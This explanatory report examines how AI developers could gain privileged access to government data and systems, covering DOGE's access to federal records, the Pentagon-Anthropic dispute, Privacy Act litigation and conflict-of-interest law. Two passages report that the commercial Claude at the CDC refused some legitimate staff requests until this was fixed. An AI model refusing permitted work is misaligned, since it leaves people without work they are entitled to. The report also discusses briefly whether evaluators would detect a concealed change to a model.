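# Safeguards against AI developers gaining privileged access to government data and systems

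## What privileged access is and what it gives an AI company

Privileged access is access to government data, systems or decisions that competitors and the public do not have. It is valuable because governments hold records on nearly everyone who lives under them, buy a great deal from private suppliers, and write the rules those suppliers must follow. Suppliers have long sought it, and AI developers (companies that build advanced AI models, together with the people who own or run them) now do too. A shipbuilder can use what it learns inside a navy ministry to sell ships, but an AI developer can use what it learns in far more markets because its product does general office work. That product may also end up reading a government agency's files and drafting its letters.

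Most of the safeguards are older than the AI industry. They include records law, conflict-of-interest law, procurement rules, security clearances, contract terms and technical limits on computer systems, plus the auditors and courts that enforce them. The best-documented tests come from the United States. In early 2025 Elon Musk, who ran the AI developer xAI as well as SpaceX and Tesla, led President Trump's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting and technology operation. Its staff gained access to record systems across the federal government. In 2026 the Pentagon and the AI developer Anthropic went to court after a dispute over how the military could use Anthropic's model, Claude.

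A principal is a person who owns or directs a company, as distinct from its ordinary staff. Musk is a principal of xAI, while an xAI engineer on loan to an agency is not. The engineer may own some shares and may work elsewhere next year, but a principal gains from whatever raises the value of the whole company and can order its staff to act on what he has learned. Contractor capture means that a supplier has so much influence over an agency that the agency serves the supplier's interests or cannot act without it. Either condition can occur alone, since an agency can depend completely on an honest supplier, and a supplier can get an agency to serve its interests even if the agency could replace it within a month.

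Much government data is available without privileged access. The federal contracts database feeds a public website, USAspending.gov, where anyone can look up what the government has promised to pay a firm. In *How DOGE is using AI in government* (West and Stanger, 2025), a Brookings Institution podcast, Allison Stanger, a political scientist at Middlebury College who wrote a book on federal outsourcing, argues that DOGE drew most of its announced savings from this public source. She worried instead about DOGE's access to the payment systems themselves, which no outsider can see.

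### Four ways in

An AI developer can get inside a government by seeing its data, placing people in its offices, running its systems or shaping its decisions.

The clearest recent example of privileged access to data is a Pentagon plan from March 2026 to let companies such as OpenAI and xAI train models on classified military material. Until then, models could read classified data but not train on it, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. Under the plan, a copy of the model trains in an accredited data centre on material such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. The Pentagon keeps ownership of the data, and company staff can see it only if they have a security clearance. But a trained model retains some of the content of its training data in its parameters, so a company that kept the trained copy would also keep some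 of the classified content.

Someone with read access can view and copy records, while someone with edit access can also change or delete them. According to *Understanding DOGE and Your Data*, a guide from Harvard's Ash Center that Stanger co-wrote, DOGE staff had read access to Treasury systems that process trillions of dollars in payments, and at least one of them had edit access for a time.

Placing employees in a government agency can give a company privileged access, even when the placement looks trivial from outside. Stanger's March 2025 article *DOGE threat* points out that SpaceX employees had government email addresses early that year at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses SpaceX's rocket launches. An internal address can get its holder into a regulator's mailing lists, shared folders and meetings while the holder still works for a company it regulates.

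A company that runs government systems may not see any government records. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that by May 2026 eight companies had approval to run their AI on Pentagon networks that handle secret data. Such a company has an advantage because officers read, search and plan with a tool whose behavior it has set.

Influence over decisions is the hardest of the four to establish, partly because a conversation that changes an official's mind isn't logged the way a database download usually is. The Commerce Department manages a $42 billion fund to bring broadband to rural areas. Under President Biden the programme favoured wiring homes directly, which left out Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. After the 2024 election the department changed its criteria and Starlink became eligible. Musk had criticised the old policy, and *Trump is enabling Musk and DOGE to flout conflicts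 of interest*, a report from the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute, suggests without proof that his large donations to Trump may have helped. An official with no stake in the outcome might also have decided that satellites were a sensible way to reach remote farms.

### What federal databases would be worth

Stanger's article is the best-known attempt to say what an AI company would gain from the data. She argues that people post online what they want others to see, whereas a Medicare claim or a tax return records something that happened, and rules and audits keep it fairly accurate. The records also span many years and cover people who never go online. She concludes that a large model trained on them could learn how policies affect outcomes, which it could not learn from web text, and that the company holding such a model would have an "almost insurmountable advantage". Medicare and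 Medicaid files would show which treatments succeed. Treasury data, in her view perhaps the most valuable, would support economic forecasting and market prediction. Infrastructure records would help the company build city-management software that local governments came to depend on.

Whether anyone took the data to train AI models is disputed. Stanger showed that there was an opportunity, because Musk controlled DOGE and some of its staff also worked at his companies. The White House press secretary denied that government data was being used to train Musk's models. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2025), in *Written Expert Testimony to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform*, said that DOGE employees had taken data out of agencies partly to train AI systems. Stanger also noted that xAI's chatbot, Grok, did not clearly deny having used such data, but this is very weak evidence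 because chatbots cannot reliably report what they were trained on.

Government data might not improve a language model as much as expected. A language model learns by predicting the next fragment of text across a large and varied body of writing. Tax returns are mostly numbers, in the same layout for everyone who files. After the first few thousand, another return teaches the model very little about language, reasoning or even tax. It mainly adds private facts about the filer, which a commercial chatbot must never repeat. Government records also don't establish cause and effect by themselves. They may show that patients who had an operation lived longer, but not whether the operation helped or surgeons chose healthier patients. Researchers address this by finding a fair comparison group, which a larger model does not provide.

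Stanger added in the podcast that, by Musk's own account, AI developers had already used up the publicly available data, so a new source would be very valuable. Language models have since improved a great deal at companies with nobody in DOGE.

Her argument is stronger for written records. Veterans' medical notes and intelligence assessments are written by experts and out of reach of web crawlers, which is presumably why the Pentagon considered training on the assessments. Case files that include outcomes may be even more useful. A disability file with the claim, the evidence, the official's ruling and the result of the appeal would be nearly ideal training data for software that decides claims. So the advantage looks real but narrow, because it would make a model better at government work but would probably do little for its general ability.

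Tables of figures are best suited to statistical models, which are much smaller than chatbots and have clear commercial uses. Someone who could see federal payments go out each day could learn that a contractor's income had dropped before its shareholders did. This information goes stale within weeks, so using it requires continuous access. A single copy of the data is enough to target customers for loans, insurance or advertising, or voters for a campaign, because incomes, employers and addresses stay roughly accurate for years.

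The Economic Policy Institute valued the government data available to DOGE at $43.4 billion by comparing DOGE with data brokers, the firms that collect and sell personal information. It reached that figure by assuming a tenth share of one estimate of the world market for such data. Nobody has measured the real value. The institute's account of who was involved is more solid. A senior DOGE staffer at the housing department was on leave from a property technology company whose reported mission was to gather hard-to-find data.

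### Rivals' bids and coming rules

A company that can see federal purchasing files can gain an advantage in winning contracts. An agency usually starts a purchase by asking the market what is available and what it costs. It then writes a request for proposals that describes what it needs, firms bid, and officials choose. A company that sees a rival's price can bid just below it. One that sees a draft of the request can start work months early, or suggest a requirement that only its own product meets. The federal government spent over $759 billion on contracts in the 2023 fiscal year, according to its own auditors, and Musk's companies held 52 contracts worth $11.8 billion over their lifetimes.

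The Economic Policy Institute asserts that Musk had access to secret contracting information about his competitors. It infers this from the broad order that set up DOGE, which told agencies to give DOGE "full and prompt access to all unclassified agency records". The institute does not identify a bid that he or his staff opened. The inference is still reasonable, and it points to a gap in the best-known American privacy statute, which protects records about individuals but not a competitor's price list.

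Advance knowledge of rules works in much the same way. A developer that learns early which safety tests a regulator will require, or which chips will need an export licence, can plan its spending while competitors have to guess. It can get this information through one colleague in the right meeting, without access to a database.

### Dependence, and the power to change or halt a system

Suppliers sometimes use free products and services to make agencies dependent on them. In 2025 Musk attacked the FAA's $2.4 billion contract with Verizon and argued that Starlink should do the work. Verizon seems to have kept the contract, but Starlink lent its equipment free to the FAA and the White House. Microsoft had earlier given agencies free services, and by the time it began to charge, changing supplier had become too expensive, a situation usually called lock-in.

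The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic showed how deeply a government can depend on an AI model. The military had used Claude since 2024 in connection with various operations, according to an appeals court order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Axios reported in *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) that Claude was the only model on the military's classified systems in February 2026. Anthropic's terms barred its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology.

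The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The health department told staff to identify their dependencies and look for alternatives. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days. Trade associations told the court that partnerships had been frozen and that member companies had to re-engineer products containing Claude. Agencies can therefore replace a chat assistant fairly easily, but replacing a model that contractors have built into other software is harder, and the agency may not even have a list of where the model is used.

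The same case bears on whether a supplier can switch off a government's AI. In its memorandum against Anthropic, the Pentagon warned that the company might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could do neither. Its role ended when it handed over the model. Once the model was running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic could not access, alter or shut it down, or see what users typed. The company also had no technical means to enforce the ban on the two uses.

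That evidence concerned a special government version of Claude. The ordinary commercial version has safeguards that can detect and sometimes interrupt activity Anthropic considers harmful. When the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the commercial version in 2025, Claude refused some staff requests until Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem. So a company's power to halt activity depends heavily on where the model runs and who operates its safeguards.

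The power to change a system is more durable, because models become outdated. Anthropic cannot patch Claude like ordinary software, so it trains a new model and the customer replaces the old one. In September 2026 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld, by two votes to one, a Pentagon order excluding Claude from its supply chain. The majority held that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour through each new version. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes its conclusion that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". This reasoning applies to every AI developer, whether or not the court was right to use it against Anthropic. The Pentagon tests each new Claude model before approving it, and the California judge found nothing in the record to explain why such tests would miss a hidden bias. It is a harder technical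 question whether they would catch a deliberate and well-concealed change, and her ruling did not depend on the answer.

According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, objected that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the danger Congress had in mind. The distinction between open and secret restrictions is useful for any supplier, because an agency can go elsewhere only if it knows about the limits. A California judge ruled in August that a parallel designation, under a different statute, was unlawful retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the Washington case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed that case as still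 open in November.

### The case for letting companies in

Governments that kept AI developers out would lose access to expertise they need. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, law professor Caputo (2026) counts 3,611 uses of AI in federal agencies' latest inventory, 445 of them classed as "high-impact", reported while the government was cutting its expert staff. Caputo describes an old dilemma in which agencies need expertise to deal with complicated technology, but the more they acquire, the harder it is for courts, legislators and the public to follow what they do. An agency without the expertise has to borrow it, and most people with expertise in advanced AI work for a handful of companies.

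The government is also short of equipment. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies did not set aside enough money in past years to build facilities for the newest chips, and they run their classified AI models mainly on Amazon's cloud, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. At the CDC, a tool refused requests from staff with a legitimate need, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this. Some contact between AI companies and the government also benefits the public. Before Anthropic released its Mythos model outside the company in April 2026, it briefed senior officials at several agencies, and it later gave government partners access for defensive security work.

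There is a serious argument for merging databases, the practice that alarms Stanger most. She grants that the attacks of 11 September 2001 succeeded partly because one arm of the government did not know what another knew. She replies that separate databases, like the separation of powers, are inefficient because they keep anyone from controlling all the information.

Testing is a weaker reason for access than developers sometimes imply. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers evaluated each Claude model themselves, using prompts that imitated real tasks, and Anthropic neither ran nor supervised the evaluation. Officials can test how a model behaves without its maker present, but they need the maker's help to fix the problems they find and to learn how the model came to behave that way. None of this requires the maker's staff to see tax returns or rivals' bids, and much of the American law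 discussed below depends on whether officials can get the help without giving the company that kind of access.

### Why one safeguard can hold while another fails

Four American bodies come up often. The Office of Government Ethics sets the ethics rules for the executive branch and oversees the agency officials who apply them. Inspectors general audit and investigate the agencies they work in. Trump dismissed a group of them early in his second term, and Stanger says they had already reported most of what DOGE claimed to discover. The Government Accountability Office works for Congress, audits federal spending and hears complaints from companies that lose a bid. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) runs hiring programmes that bring in outsiders and holds federal staff records that outsiders want.

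No single body reviews all of a company's access, because each safeguard covers something different. Records law governs files and who may open them. Ethics law covers individuals' money, and personal clearances cover their trustworthiness. Procurement rules and company clearances apply to the firm. Contract terms bind the two parties to what they agreed, and technical limits control what a user or supplier is able to do on the system. Anthropic, for example, had a Top Secret company clearance after 18 months of vetting, and its product had passed the government's cloud security reviews, but its relationship with the government collapsed over a contract clause.

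An AI company can gain an unfair advantage from privileged access even when that access passes every check that was run. Suppose a company lends an engineer to a tax agency. Her background check is clean. The agency makes her a temporary employee, so she may lawfully open the records her project needs, and the system logs every file she views. The company complies with its contract, which forbids it to train on tax data. But she holds shares in the company and spends six months learning how the agency's software fails. When her employer bids to replace that software the next year, rival bidders are at a disadvantage because they lack her knowledge, and none of the checks covered that risk.

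## Rules on who may see government records

The Privacy Act of 1974 is the main American law on who may see the government's files about people. Congress passed it after Watergate, and its chief sponsor, Senator Sam Ervin, argued that there must be limits on what the government can know about each citizen. Judge John Bates recounts this history in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), from one of two lawsuits that closely tested DOGE's compliance with the Act. Judge Denise Cote, who heard the other in New York, found a violation on broadly similar facts, while Bates concluded that he could not yet decide.

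### What the Privacy Act forbids and permits

The Privacy Act defines a record as any information about an individual that an agency keeps together with a name, Social Security number, fingerprint, photograph or other identifier. The Act's limits on sharing apply only to records in a "system of records", a collection that the agency searches by name or identifier. The limits therefore cover an employee's personnel folder, but generally not a memo that mentions the same employee in a folder that officials search by project.

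An agency may not disclose such a record to any person or other agency without the individual's written consent unless one of twelve exceptions applies. Most of these cover one kind of recipient, such as the Census Bureau, a court or a committee of Congress. An AI company's staff would normally get access under the need-to-know exception or the "routine use" exception.

The need-to-know exception lets an agency show a record to its own officers and employees "who have a need for the record in the performance of their duties". The agency therefore has to establish that the person works for it and needs the record. AFGE's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Support of Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief by the American Federation of Government Employees, a federal workers' union, describes how courts check each point. For need, they follow *Bigelow v. Department of Defense*, an appeals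 decision from 2000, and ask whether the official examined the record in connection with his assigned duties and had to examine it to perform them properly. For employment, they consider who supervises the person and whose work the person does, not just the job title. That can be hard to settle because federal staff often work on loan to another agency, an arrangement called a detail.

The Privacy Act lets an agency share a record outside the agency for a "routine use", meaning a purpose compatible with the one for which it collected the record. The agency must first describe the use in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, and give the public 30 days to comment. Agencies write their own lists of routine uses, and a common entry allows disclosure to contractors who work on the record system. A company can therefore lawfully hold personal records without any of its staff joining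 the government. If the company runs a whole system of records for an agency, the Act's rules apply to that system, and the company's staff face the same criminal penalties as officials.

The requirement that a use be "compatible" with the purpose for which records were collected would cause problems for an AI developer. Suppose the agency that pays disability benefits hires a developer to build software that drafts its decisions. Training that software on old claim files plausibly serves the purpose for which claimants provided their medical histories, but it is very hard to argue that training the developer's commercial chatbot on them does. A less clear case is when the developer trains only the agency's software on the files, then uses what its engineers learned in its commercial products. The Act does little to restrict this because no record has been transferred.

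Agencies must also protect records with administrative, technical and physical safeguards against threats they can anticipate. A federal appeals court read this as a duty to take "basic, known, and available steps" in a case about the Office of Personnel Management, from which hackers had stolen the records of more than 21 million people in a breach that came to light in 2015. Agencies must also record the date, purpose and recipient of each disclosure. Congress exempted need-to-know disclosures from this requirement, presumably because a benefits clerk may open thousands of files a year.

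### Companies, foreigners and data without names

The Act defines an individual as a US citizen or a lawful permanent resident. It therefore doesn't cover company records, such as a chip maker's production figures or a rival AI developer's safety test results, or records about most foreigners. In March 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gave a DOGE staff member access to a portal with health data and photographs of migrant children who had arrived without their parents. The Act would protect any of the children's sponsors who are citizens or permanent residents, but hardly any of the children.

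The Privacy Act of 1974 also doesn't cover anonymised data, since a table without names or identifiers contains no records as the Act defines them. This gap matters because a date of birth, sex and postcode together are enough to single out most Americans, and someone with a second database can often restore the names. A trained AI model fits the Act's definitions just as poorly. It may retain information from its training files, but nobody retrieves that information by Social Security number in the way the drafters had in mind.

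Other laws fill some of these gaps, and tax secrecy is the strictest. Section 6103 of the tax code protects the returns of companies as well as people, and it lets Treasury staff see them for tax administration only where their duties require it. Congress wrote the exceptions into the statute, so an agency cannot add one by publishing a notice. An official who discloses a return without authority risks up to five years in prison, and one who looks at a return out of curiosity risks up to one year. The law does not protect figures that cannot be linked to a particular taxpayer. Tax data also moves between agencies. In a case about DOGE's access at the Education Department, OPM and the Treasury, the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland listed federal tax information among the records involved, along with the incomes, assets and family details of people with student loans.

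The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal official to disclose a firm's trade secrets, processes, profits or similar business information learned on the job, unless another law authorises the disclosure. The penalty is up to a year in prison and the loss of the job. Only the Justice Department can prosecute. The Supreme Court held in 1979 that a firm cannot sue under this law, although it can ask a court to set aside an agency's decision to release its data. The Act is also poorly suited to principals, because it only covers disclosure. An ordinary employee on loan who wants to help his company has to tell someone there what he saw, but an owner who serves as an official can use a competitor's figures to make better decisions without telling anyone.

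The Federal Information Security Modernization Act has the broadest scope because it applies to all of an agency's information, whoever it concerns, and to systems that contractors run for the agency. Agency heads must protect the information in proportion to the risk and follow federal technical standards, including least privilege, the rule that each user gets only the access a task requires. The act governs how agencies manage security. Auditors report on compliance, but a firm cannot sue under the act if an outsider reads its bid.

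### How DOGE staff got in

President Trump opened government systems through three executive orders. The first, on 20 January 2025, set up DOGE and required every agency head to form a DOGE team of at least four employees within 30 days, chosen in consultation with DOGE's central office. It also required agencies to open their records to that office "to the maximum extent consistent with law". The second, on 26 February, assigned the teams to review contracts and grants. The third, on 20 March, required agencies to share their data with each other and ordered that the Labor Department's leadership and its designees get "unfettered access" to unemployment claims, which the department's inspector general had kept under strict controls. The next day, the department gave two DOGE staff access to the claims system.

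Luke Farritor, a new hire at the General Services Administration, started on detail at HHS on 21 January. On his second day HHS gave him administrator access to the system that pays out its grants and holds grantees' Social Security numbers. HHS normally reserves that system for people who need it for their duties and hold a high-level clearance. Over the next weeks it gave him access to eight more sensitive systems, two of which he opened. HHS declined to tell the court how many agencies he was working for at the time. In February it gave access to two other DOGE staff whose employment status then is still uncertain. By spring the DOGE team also had access to Medicare patients' names, diagnosis codes and medical notes, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia.

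If a central DOGE office had read HHS files, HHS would have been disclosing records to another agency, which the Act forbids without consent or an exception. Each agency instead hired DOGE staff or took them on detail, which brought them, at least on paper, within the need-to-know exception. The lawsuits were largely about whether they met that exception in practice.

### AFGE v. OPM

OPM holds files on tens of millions of current and former federal employees, contractors and job applicants. The files include health and bank details and information about relatives. *Opinion and Order* (Cote, 2025) summarises the unions' allegation that at least six DOGE agents gained access to all of OPM's personnel systems on inauguration day. Their access was "administrative", meaning they could alter software, data and the logs of their own activity.

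OPM's internal emails later showed that its technical staff received what one document calls a "911-esque" call around 20 January and gave three engineers administrative access. On 28 January the IT director told them that three more engineers needed access that day. By 7 February all 16 agents on AFGE's list had administrative access to at least one system, and at least 14 systems were open to some of them. Cote counted 20 people, according to SC Media's *Federal judge rules OPM access for DOGE personnel was unlawful* (2026).

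OPM did little to vet the 16 agents. Three completed cybersecurity training before they got access. OPM told the court that three more did so on 19 February, the day of a filing deadline in the lawsuit, but it produced no records of this. There is no evidence that the other ten had any training. Charles Ezell, OPM's acting director, had told staff that the engineers "won't have a lot of time" for presentations about the systems. One agent's previous employer had fired him after an internal investigation into leaked company information, and OPM did not look into the matter even after it learned of press reports. Meanwhile, career staff in the technology office lost some of their permissions and could no longer see what the newcomers were doing. AFGE is a party to the case and picked the worst facts, but it took most of them from OPM's papers.

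The unions and three individual workers sued on 11 February 2025. Cote held that the Privacy Act does not provide the kind of order they wanted, so they relied mainly on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court set aside an agency decision that breaks another law. They also had to show an injury, which is not obvious when nobody has published or stolen anything. Cote compared the access to intrusion upon seclusion, an old civil wrong that is complete once a person pries into someone's private affairs, even if they never repeat what they found.

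On 9 June 2025 she found that the unions would probably win, and on 20 June she entered an injunction that blocked DOGE agents' access while the case went on. Two of her holdings will matter beyond OPM. The first is that an agency discloses a record when it gives someone access to it, even if that person never logs in. The second is that a belief that someone may need a record in the future does not establish a need for it. OPM had relied on such a belief. Ezell had written in January that there were no "immediate plans to change anything" but that the agency might have to move quickly, and OPM's chief information officer later testified that the agents "may have a need" for their permissions.

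By then, five months had passed and at least four DOGE agents had logged in. OPM's staff had also extracted personal information and given it to DOGE agents at least twice, once for a new system to email the whole federal workforce and once for a project on retirement services.

The government then argued that the case was moot, meaning there was nothing left to decide. Only five DOGE agents still worked at OPM, none could see the workers' data, and the agency had written new access rules. On 19 December 2025 Cote refused to end the case, reasoning that OPM could withdraw the new rules as easily as it had adopted them. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Must Face Lawsuit Over DOGE Data Access* quotes her as saying the question was whether OPM had broken the law "in spite of its procedures". I think this is the most useful point in the litigation for anyone who designs safeguards,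 since OPM already had training requirements and access controls in January 2025 and its leaders bypassed them.

The government had also kept the agents' names under seal, citing the risk of harassment. On 1 April 2026 Cote ordered it to refile its records with all 16 names visible. According to *DOGE Workers Must Be Named in Data Access Lawsuit, Judge Orders* (Kullgren, 2026), she reasoned that the evidence of danger was general, that the names had already come out through the press and other court files, and that the public could not judge how the government handled the data without knowing whom it had trusted with it.

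The judge gave her final ruling on the law on 20 October 2026. She found that OPM had broken two provisions of the Privacy Act, the ban on disclosure and the duty to keep records secure. She said the government barely defended the access as lawful and argued mainly that the case was moot. It never explained why modernising OPM's systems required personal data when earlier modernisation projects had managed without it, according to FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules* (2026). She again rejected the mootness argument. DOGE's temporary organisation had expired in July, but the January 2025 order left the rest of DOGE's work in place, and OPM seemed to have made its reforms more because of the court's deadlines than because it had changed its mind. She ruled for the government on one claim, the allegation that DOGE had exceeded its legal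 powers.

At the end of October, Cote had yet to choose a remedy. The unions want her to order the deletion of any copies that left OPM's systems. The government replied in its July brief that no agent still has access and that OPM found no evidence of extraction or improper sharing, according to The Dispute Index's *OPM's DOGE data access broke the Privacy Act, judge rules* (2026). How reassuring this is depends on how thoroughly OPM looked, and AFGE points to a declaration in which the agency said it planned no further steps over past access.

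### One engineer, tested step by step

Riccardo Biasini is a good case for the need-to-know test because the two sides disagree directly about him. He joined OPM as a senior adviser on 20 January 2025 and had earlier worked for the Boring Company, Musk's tunnelling firm. He had administrative access to four systems, including the health insurance files of federal and postal workers, and ordinary access to two more, including the electronic personnel folders. He is one of the three agents who completed the cybersecurity training before getting access, so training is not an issue in his case.

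The evidence leans towards him being an employee of DOGE rather than OPM. OPM had appointed him, and its acting chief information officer declared under oath in September 2025 that he was not on detail to any other agency or to DOGE. But OPM did not pay him, he worked there intermittently, and colleagues called him a "DOGE engineer". DOGE's own staff list, which surfaced in another lawsuit, shows him on detail to DOGE from 27 January, and DOGE's standard agreement puts people on detail under its administrator's supervision. Cote had already held that someone on detail to several agencies is the employee of only one at a time. Some judges would still send the case to trial because the OPM declaration conflicts with the other evidence.

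His task is harder to identify. OPM said the engineers had to be ready to change its systems, but in the week they arrived, its acting director wrote that no changes were planned. Being ready for unassigned work does not count as a duty under *Bigelow*.

Even if Biasini had been assigned to rebuild the software behind the health insurance files, he could have worked from the program code and the database layout and tested his changes on invented patients. David Nesting, a technologist who testified for the unions, described projects to modernise visa processing and health insurance systems that needed no access to the real data. He compared this to modernising bank vaults, which does not require the contents of everyone's vault. The unions' brief names four agents who logged in to OPM's systems, and Biasini is not among them. If he never opened the files, he is unlikely to have needed them.

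He therefore fails the need requirement even if OPM wins the argument about employment. Not every court would agree. In *American Federation of Teachers v. Bessent* (2025), two of three judges on a federal appeals panel in Virginia thought it natural that someone hired to modernise an agency's systems would need administrator access to them. AFGE answers that the panel had a thinner record and no expert testimony. A request for the full court to rehear the case was pending in April 2026. Even under the panel's approach, Biasini would have needed a genuine modernisation task, though that would probably have been enough.

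### AFL-CIO v. Department of Labor

Bates's case covered HHS and the Labor Department. In February 2025 he turned down two requests from the unions for an emergency order, the second because they had not shown that the DOGE staff probably either were not agency employees or did not need the records. In late June, a week after Cote's injunction took effect, he denied an injunction because the unions had not shown that they would suffer irreparable harm.

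On 31 March 2026 the judge declined to give either side judgment on the main claims. He accepted that the unions could sue, since DOGE staff had opened systems holding their members' medical and unemployment data. But he found "real disputes over facts foundational to plaintiffs' APA claims", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Data Access Lawsuit Shifts to Fight Over Employment Status*. The parties disagreed about whether the agencies had changed their access policies for DOGE, and whether DOGE had arranged its staff's jobs so that they were not really the agencies' employees. As in New York, the government defeated the claim that DOGE had exceeded its powers.

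The results probably differed more because of the evidence than because of any disagreement about the Act. OPM's leaders had written that they had no plans for the access they were granting, which settled the question of need regardless of who employed the engineers. At HHS and Labor, the DOGE teams could cite a presidential order to review grants and contracts, which gave them an obvious reason to open a grants system. Those cases therefore depended far more on who employed the team members, and the employment papers were confusing. Marko Elez, for example, was a new hire at both Labor and the Treasury and was on detail to DOGE and at least three other agencies.

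The dispute over policies shows a weakness in suing under the Administrative Procedure Act. A court can set aside only a final decision, and an agency that grants access through phone calls and individual requests can deny having made one. Cote still treated OPM's conduct as a decision. Another Washington judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, did not find such a decision in the case over the Treasury's payment data, and Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Defeats Unions' Bid to Deny Access to Treasury Payment Data* (2026) reports that the unions lost on that ground in March 2026.

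### The engineer who passes

Most of what went wrong at OPM came from haste, and a more patient agency could avoid it. If a tax agency pays the AI company's engineer, supervises her and puts her assignment in writing, none of the facts that counted against Biasini apply to her. She satisfies the need-to-know exception, and as an employee with tax duties she would probably satisfy the tax secrecy law too.

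An official's ties to another employer have little bearing on her access to records under the Act, which does not bar her because of where she used to work, where she will work next or whose shares she owns. AFGE counted 11 of the 16 agents as former staff of organisations linked to Musk, but it offered this as a sign of who really directed them.

AI projects also make it easier to prove a need for access to records. Nesting's testimony was persuasive because engineers can rebuild software without looking at the data inside it. They cannot train or test a fraud-detection model that way, because the model has to learn from real claims, including fraudulent ones. An agency that wants such a model therefore needs to let someone process a very large number of records, possibly all of them. A careful agency would first replace names with codes, but the work would still require far more data than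 a software upgrade does.

If she copies the files for her company, she breaks the law. But the Act does not stop her from taking what she has learned about the agency's weaknesses back to her employer, because that knowledge is not a record. The agency may not be able to reconstruct what she saw, because the Act does not require it to keep an account of disclosures to its own employees.

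## Conflict-of-interest law for officials with AI interests

The engineer who satisfied the Privacy Act still held shares in the company that lent her to the tax agency. Section 208 of title 18 of the US Code, a criminal statute from 1962, bars executive-branch officials from working on matters in which they have a financial stake. Violators can face up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the violation was wilful.

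### The elements of the offence

The U.S. Code makes it a crime for an official to take part "personally and substantially" in a "particular matter" when he knows that he or someone closely tied to him has a financial interest in it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009) explains these terms with dozens of examples and adds that the matter must have a "direct and predictable effect" on the interest. The statute covers paid and unpaid officers and employees of the executive branch and the independent agencies. It generally doesn't cover a contractor's staff who work in a government building.

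An official participates personally by acting directly, or by directly and actively supervising a subordinate who acts. Participation is substantial if it is significant to the matter. Giving advice or a single approval can be enough, but being in charge of the office is not. In an example from the regulations, a personnel specialist who owns $20,000 of stock in a company under investigation may tell the investigators about their staffing limits, because that is a side issue.

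A particular matter focuses on specific people or companies, or on "a discrete and identifiable class of persons". A rule for meat-packing plants qualifies, but a safety rule for every employer does not. By the same logic, a contract for a chatbot is a particular matter, and so is a rule that binds only developers of the most powerful AI models. A national plan to spread AI through the economy probably isn't, although one part of it may be. Similarly, under the regulations, a health-care reform bill as a whole falls outside § 208, but work on a section that limits drug prices falls inside it.

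The effect on the official's finances is direct if there is a close causal link between the decision and the gain or loss. It is predictable if the possibility of that effect is real and not speculative. The size of the gain doesn't matter, but a gain that a company gets only because the whole economy grew doesn't count.

A financial interest can come from shares, a salary or a job offer. The interests of a spouse, minor child or general partner count as the official's own. So do those of any organisation the official serves as an officer, director, trustee, partner or employee, or is negotiating a job with. If the engineer is still employed by her company, she therefore cannot advise on buying its software, even if she owns no shares.

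Section 208 restricts which matters officials work on, but not what information they can access. An official who does not take part in a contract award may still be able to read the bids. A separate ethics regulation forbids using non-public information for private gain, but agencies enforce it through discipline, up to dismissal. Dismissal is a weak deterrent for a temporary official who owns a company.

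### How an official can comply

An official with a conflict can recuse himself, sell the asset, rely on an exemption for small holdings or get a waiver.

An official who recuses doesn't take part in the matter and tells whoever assigned the work. Most officials don't have to recuse in writing, so outsiders usually have no document they can request to check that an adviser took no part. Recusal also works poorly for some jobs. An AI investor hired to advise on AI policy, for example, would have almost nothing left to do.

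An official who sells the asset can then work on the matter, and may be able to postpone the tax if the agency directs the sale. Listed shares are easy to sell, but a stake in a start-up may have no buyer, or may be held in a fund that the official cannot break up.

The exemptions for small shareholdings apply only to publicly traded securities, and officials must count securities owned by their spouse and minor children toward the limit. In 2025 xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic were all private, so an official who owned even one share in any of them could not use these exemptions.

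The official responsible for the appointment grants the usual waiver. That official must receive full disclosure and then decide in writing, beforehand, that the interest is too small to be likely to compromise the person's work for the government. Temporary officials on advisory committees face an easier test, which requires that the need for their services outweigh the potential conflict. In both cases, the part of government that wanted to hire the person usually makes the decision. The public can request a copy of the waiver.

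### One official, two assignments

Suppose an official at the Commerce Department owns $20,000 of listed shares in an AI company, and her family owns none. She is assigned to advise on buying the company's chatbot. Because the company is a party to the matter, the limit on her holdings is $15,000, which the Office of Government Ethics' *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002) raised from $5,000. She must step aside, sell at least $5,000 worth or get a waiver. If she had started with $14,000 of shares, she could have begun the work, but she would have had to stop once she knew that a rising price had put her over the limit.

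If the department were considering only a rival's chatbot, her company would be affected without being a party. The limit would then be $25,000 across all the affected companies, and she could take part.

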